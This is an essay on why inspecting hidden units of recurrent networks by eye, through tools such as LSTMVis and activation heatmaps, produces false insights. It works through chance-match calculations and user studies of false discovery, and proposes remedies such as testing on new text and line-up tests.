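Two layers, five thresholds and four edge settings give 40 versions of the search for each phrase, or 400 for ten phrases. If each version had a 1% chance of producing something that looks meaningful by luck, and the versions were independent, at least one would do so 98% of the time. The real risk is lower because thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 select many of the same units, but readers who see only the final version can't tell by how much.

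*The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) takes its title from Gelman and Loken's name for this problem. A user can run into it without trying all 400 versions. Someone who tries a single phrase and raises the threshold because the first plot looks cluttered has still let the data influence the search.

The user of an activation heatmap doesn't set a threshold but still chooses the unit, the passage and usually the property. The choice of property probably matters most. A person who sees a cell activate in a passage of dialogue could call it a quotation cell, a speech cell or an informal-language cell, and will naturally pick the name that best fits that passage.

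### Units that fit a pattern by chance

The newspaper model in the LSTMVis paper had 650 units in each layer. Suppose that each unit is on at 20% of words, at random, whatever the text. A user selects a three-word phrase and requires the units to be off on both sides, so the pattern is off, on, on, on, off. The expected number of units that fit is

$$650 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8 \approx 3.3$$

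At least one unit will fit about 96% of the time, so finding a few units that switch on at the start of a short phrase and off at the end is no evidence that the network represents the phrase.

Real units often change slowly, which alters the calculation. Let $r$ be a unit's lag-one correlation. If the unit is still on at 20% of words overall, an "on" unit stays on with probability $0.2 + 0.8r$. For a phrase of $L$ words with "off" on both sides, the expected number of matches becomes

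$$650 \times 0.128\,(1-r)^2\,(0.2+0.8r)^{L-1}$$

The table gives the number of the 650 units that would fit each pattern by chance:

| Lag-one correlation | Average run of "on" words | On for 3 words | Off, on for 3, off | Off, on for 10, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 47 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 110 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the user doesn't set the edges, the selection includes many slow units, because a slow unit that is on at the first word will probably stay on for the next two. Setting the edges removes most of the very slow units, which rarely switch on and off again within a few words, but moderately slow units still fit the short pattern more often than fast ones do.

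The most surprising results are in the last column. A chance match to a ten-word phrase is practically impossible with fast units, but a user who tries ten such phrases with slow units should expect about four matches. One long, steady run is therefore less impressive than repeated switching at the right places.

The calculation also treats the units as independent. If many of them rise and fall together, the expected number of chance matches stays the same, but the user will often find none and occasionally find a dozen units that all fit the phrase. Those dozen look like strong confirmation, though they may be a single coincidence.

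### What the top matches leave out

After selecting units, LSTMVis displays the 50 passages that match best. Suppose that a text contains 100,000 noun phrases and 150,000 other phrases, and that the selected units behave like this:

| | Noun phrases | Other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Units on | 1,200 | 800 |
| Units off | 98,800 | 149,200 |

All 50 matches come from the top row. The ranking favours passages where the units behave most as they did in the user's example, which was a noun phrase, so all 50 could easily be noun phrases. That would be evidence of some link between the units and noun phrases, but the user might conclude that these are noun-phrase units, even though 40% of the phrases that activate them are something else and they don't activate on almost 99% of noun phrases.

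A few of the 800 false alarms may rank high enough to appear in the list, but the user won't see the rest. None of the missed noun phrases can appear, because the tool can list only passages where a minimum number of the selected units are on.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits a hypothesis already held. LSTMVis seems likely to encourage it, because the tool starts from the user's hypothesis and returns the passages most like the user's example. Strobelt and colleagues' evaluation covered web traffic, comments and feature requests. It did not measure confirmation bias or test whether users reached correct conclusions, so the claim that LSTMVis makes people biased is an inference from its design.

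According to the web logs, visitors often tried to repeat the examples in the introductory video. They were looking for patterns they already knew about, but that is a normal way to learn a new tool.

### Horse races and motorbike races

Top examples also depend on the text that the researcher searches. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compares the top examples in a collection of picture captions with artificial inputs that an algorithm built to activate a unit as strongly as possible. It uses a system with two GRUs, one that predicts the next word of a caption and one that predicts features of the picture.

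To build an input, the algorithm starts with a blend of all the known words at each of five positions. It repeatedly adjusts the blends to raise the unit's value, and gradually forces each blend towards a single word.

The researchers call one unit the "race" neuron. Its highest value for any five words in the captions was 9.45, for "finish line at a horse". The artificial input reached 13.32 and included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (the spelling in the model's dictionary). Someone who saw only the caption would probably conclude that the unit was about horse racing, but the artificial input suggests that it also responds to motorbike racing.

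The "race" neuron is an output unit, unlike the quotation cell, which is a hidden unit. Its value is the network's score for "race" as the next word. This makes it a useful test, because we know what the unit is for, and it should respond to both kinds of race. The single best caption described it too narrowly.

The comparison puts the captions at a slight disadvantage, since a list of the best 20 might well have included a motorbike race. The artificial inputs also have a weakness, because they are strings of words unlike anything the network processed in training.

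The same problem arises with grammar. The best captions for units in the picture-predicting GRU contained words such as "a" and "and", while the artificial inputs rarely did. Poerner and colleagues conclude that this GRU mostly ignores such words. They appear in the best captions because people use them when writing captions. Similarly, almost any passage from a novel is grammatical, so grammatical top matches don't show that a unit responds to grammar.

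A single hidden unit may not have a meaningful top example. The researchers note that hidden units in a GRU easily reach their maximum value. Thousands of passages could then have nearly the same top activation, and tiny differences would decide which ones the user sees.

### False insights when the truth is known

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people artificial data to measure how often they saw patterns that weren't there. Over 60% of the insights people reported were false.

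*Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* (Hullman and Gelman, 2021) describes a study in which 28 moderately experienced analysts used an interactive charting tool and reported any observations they considered reliable. The researchers tracked the analysts' eyes and questioned them to find out which comparisons they had made.

*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of lecture slides about the study, describes its design in more detail. The data described imaginary shoppers or sleepers, with 12 or 10 attributes such as age, income and stress level. The researchers linked the attributes in pairs and left all other combinations unrelated. On average, each participant reported 5.5 insights and made another 22 comparisons without reporting anything.

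The 60% depends heavily on how many real patterns there were to find. Twelve attributes make 66 pairs, and only six of them had a real relationship, so someone who named pairs at random would be wrong 91% of the time. The participants probably did better than that, although the comparison is rough because many of their insights were about averages or the shapes of distributions.

The base rate matters in the same way when people inspect units by eye. Suppose a viewer recognises 80% of clean units and mistakes 10% of the others for clean ones. In a network where 5% of units are clean, about 70% of the units the viewer picks will not be clean, compared with about 11% in a network where half are clean.

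*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) points out two other limits of the 60% figure. The participants had no incentive to be careful, so some may have tried to report as many insights as possible. The charts also didn't show how uncertain the averages were. In a study by Battle and Heer, people answered specific questions about data, and at most 25% of their answers were wrong.

Sarma and colleagues then ran an experiment with incentives. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing profits for 20 of a region's 200 stores, and decided which regions were profitable on average. The researchers compared these decisions with those from two statistical procedures, one that tested each region separately and one that used a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

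People who saw the uncertainty as an interval or a curve did better than the uncorrected tests but worse than the corrected ones. People who saw only the individual data points did worse than both. An activation heatmap is more like the plain data points, because it shows a unit's values on one passage but not how much they would differ on another.

### How data scientists read interpretability displays

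The charts in these studies showed ordinary data, whereas Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested displays meant to explain a model. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, and one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature, such as age or education, affects the predictions.

The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike at that age in the predicted chance of a high income. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with age. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

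One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Similarly, someone looking at a heatmap can treat a striking picture as an explanation and then come up with the reason themselves.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the other group did. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicions.

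This is good evidence that technically trained people can take interpretability displays at face value. It is only indirect evidence about recurrent networks, because these tools explain predictions made from a table of features, and the participants did not look at units or coloured text. Researchers who spend months studying one network may also be more careful than participants in a short exercise.

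### Exploration followed by a test

People need not stop browsing, however. John Tukey, the statistician who popularised exploratory data analysis in the 1960s, compared exploration to a detective developing hunches that a jury must later judge. He valued simple graphs because they reveal things nobody thought to look for. But, as Pu and Kay recall, he also called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

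The best evidence for this defence comes from the study with the 60% error rate. Zgraggen and colleagues turned the participants' insights into statistical hypotheses and tested them in three ways. Garg and Wang give the share of false discoveries among the insights that passed:

| How the researchers tested the insights | False discoveries |
|---|---|
| On the data that had suggested them | 11% |
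| On the same data, also correcting for the unreported comparisons | about 6% |
| On new data | 4.6% |

Most of the insights people reported were false, but a test on new data removed nearly all of the false ones, so cherry-picking during exploration did little lasting damage. The second row shows that testing on the original data can work almost as well, but only if someone has recorded every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. People who browse hidden units rarely keep such a record.

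Someone also has to be able to run the test, which wasn't possible in the study of vague privacy policies.

Hullman and Gelman argue that exploration and testing are harder to separate than Tukey's analogy suggests. In their view, any exploratory graph is a comparison with what the viewer expects, even if the viewer never states it. I find this persuasive for heatmaps. A cell looks remarkable only in comparison with the viewer's idea of an unremarkable cell, and most readers of the 2015 paper had never seen an unremarkable cell.

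### Making inspection more reliable

A paper could easily improve on this by showing 20 randomly drawn cells next to its four best ones, so that readers see what a typical cell looks like. Such a sample is too small to measure the base rate, because if 5% of cells were clean, it would contain none of them 36% of the time.

Researchers can also fix their criteria before looking at a cell's activations. For a quotation cell, they would need to decide what value counts as on, whether the quotation marks are part of the quotation, and whether the cell should stay on when "he said" interrupts a speech. If they decide afterwards, they can excuse almost any error.

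Some experimental evidence supports stating expectations before looking at the data. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues asked people to draw the relationship they expected between two variables before showing them scatterplots, some of which were misleading. They made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than people who gave their views only after seeing the plots.

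The effect may be smaller for hidden units. The questions drew on common knowledge, such as how programmers' income relates to their free time, so people's expectations were often accurate. Hardly anyone has reliable expectations about what a particular LSTM cell does. Stating a hypothesis could also make people more attached to it.

Testing units on new text is the most effective way to filter out chance matches. In the earlier example with fast units, about 3.3 units fit a three-word phrase by chance. Each has roughly a 0.5% chance of fitting the next phrase of the same kind, so the expected number that fit both phrases is 0.017. Slow units are more of a problem, but they too would rarely fit several new phrases in a row.

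Testing a unit on new text won't reveal that its description is consistently a little wrong. A cell that tracks informal language, for example, will also look like a quotation cell in the next novel. A tool could catch this error by showing random passages from all four categories in the earlier table instead of the 50 best matches. These would include counterexamples, such as quotations where the unit is off and ordinary narration where it is on. If the unit misses 30% of quotations, a random sample of ten would include at least one miss 97% of the time.

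People may still overlook counterexamples they are shown. In a second experiment by Koonchanok and colleagues, highlighting where the data conflicted with people's stated beliefs brought no significant further improvement. Calculating a score alongside visual inspection would therefore be better.

### The line-up test

In a line-up, a viewer has to pick the real picture out of a group of decoys. Buja and colleagues proposed this way of testing whether a pattern in a graph is more than noise, and Koonchanok and colleagues report that people sometimes do better at it than standard statistical tests. For a heatmap, it would work like this:

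1. A researcher creates 19 null heatmaps, which show what the display looks like when the claimed structure is absent.
2. A computer places the real heatmap among them at random.
3. Someone who has never seen the real heatmap picks the one that stands out most.

If the real heatmap is no different from the others, the viewer will pick it one time in 20, which matches the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five line-ups on different passages, a viewer would pick at least three of the real heatmaps by luck only about once in 860 tries. Five people looking at the same line-up would be weaker evidence, because the same chance feature could lead them all to pick the same picture.

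The choice of decoys determines what the test shows. Decoys made by shifting a unit's colours along the text test whether the colours line up with the quotations, while heatmaps from untrained networks test whether training produced the pattern. Shuffled colours would make poor decoys because, as Koonchanok and colleagues warn, the answer can then be obvious.

The decoys must also go through the same selection as the real heatmap. If a researcher picked the best-looking of 1,024 cells and placed it among 19 cells drawn at random, it would look better than all 19 about 98% of the time, even if all the cells were equally meaningless. A fair decoy is the best cell from a complete search of an untrained network, so this line-up requires 19 such searches. The decoys' colour scales must also match those of the real heatmap.

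A viewer who picks the right heatmap might be responding to something other than quotations, such as smoother colours. To check, the researcher can ask the viewer what stood out, turn the answer into a rule, and test that rule on new text.
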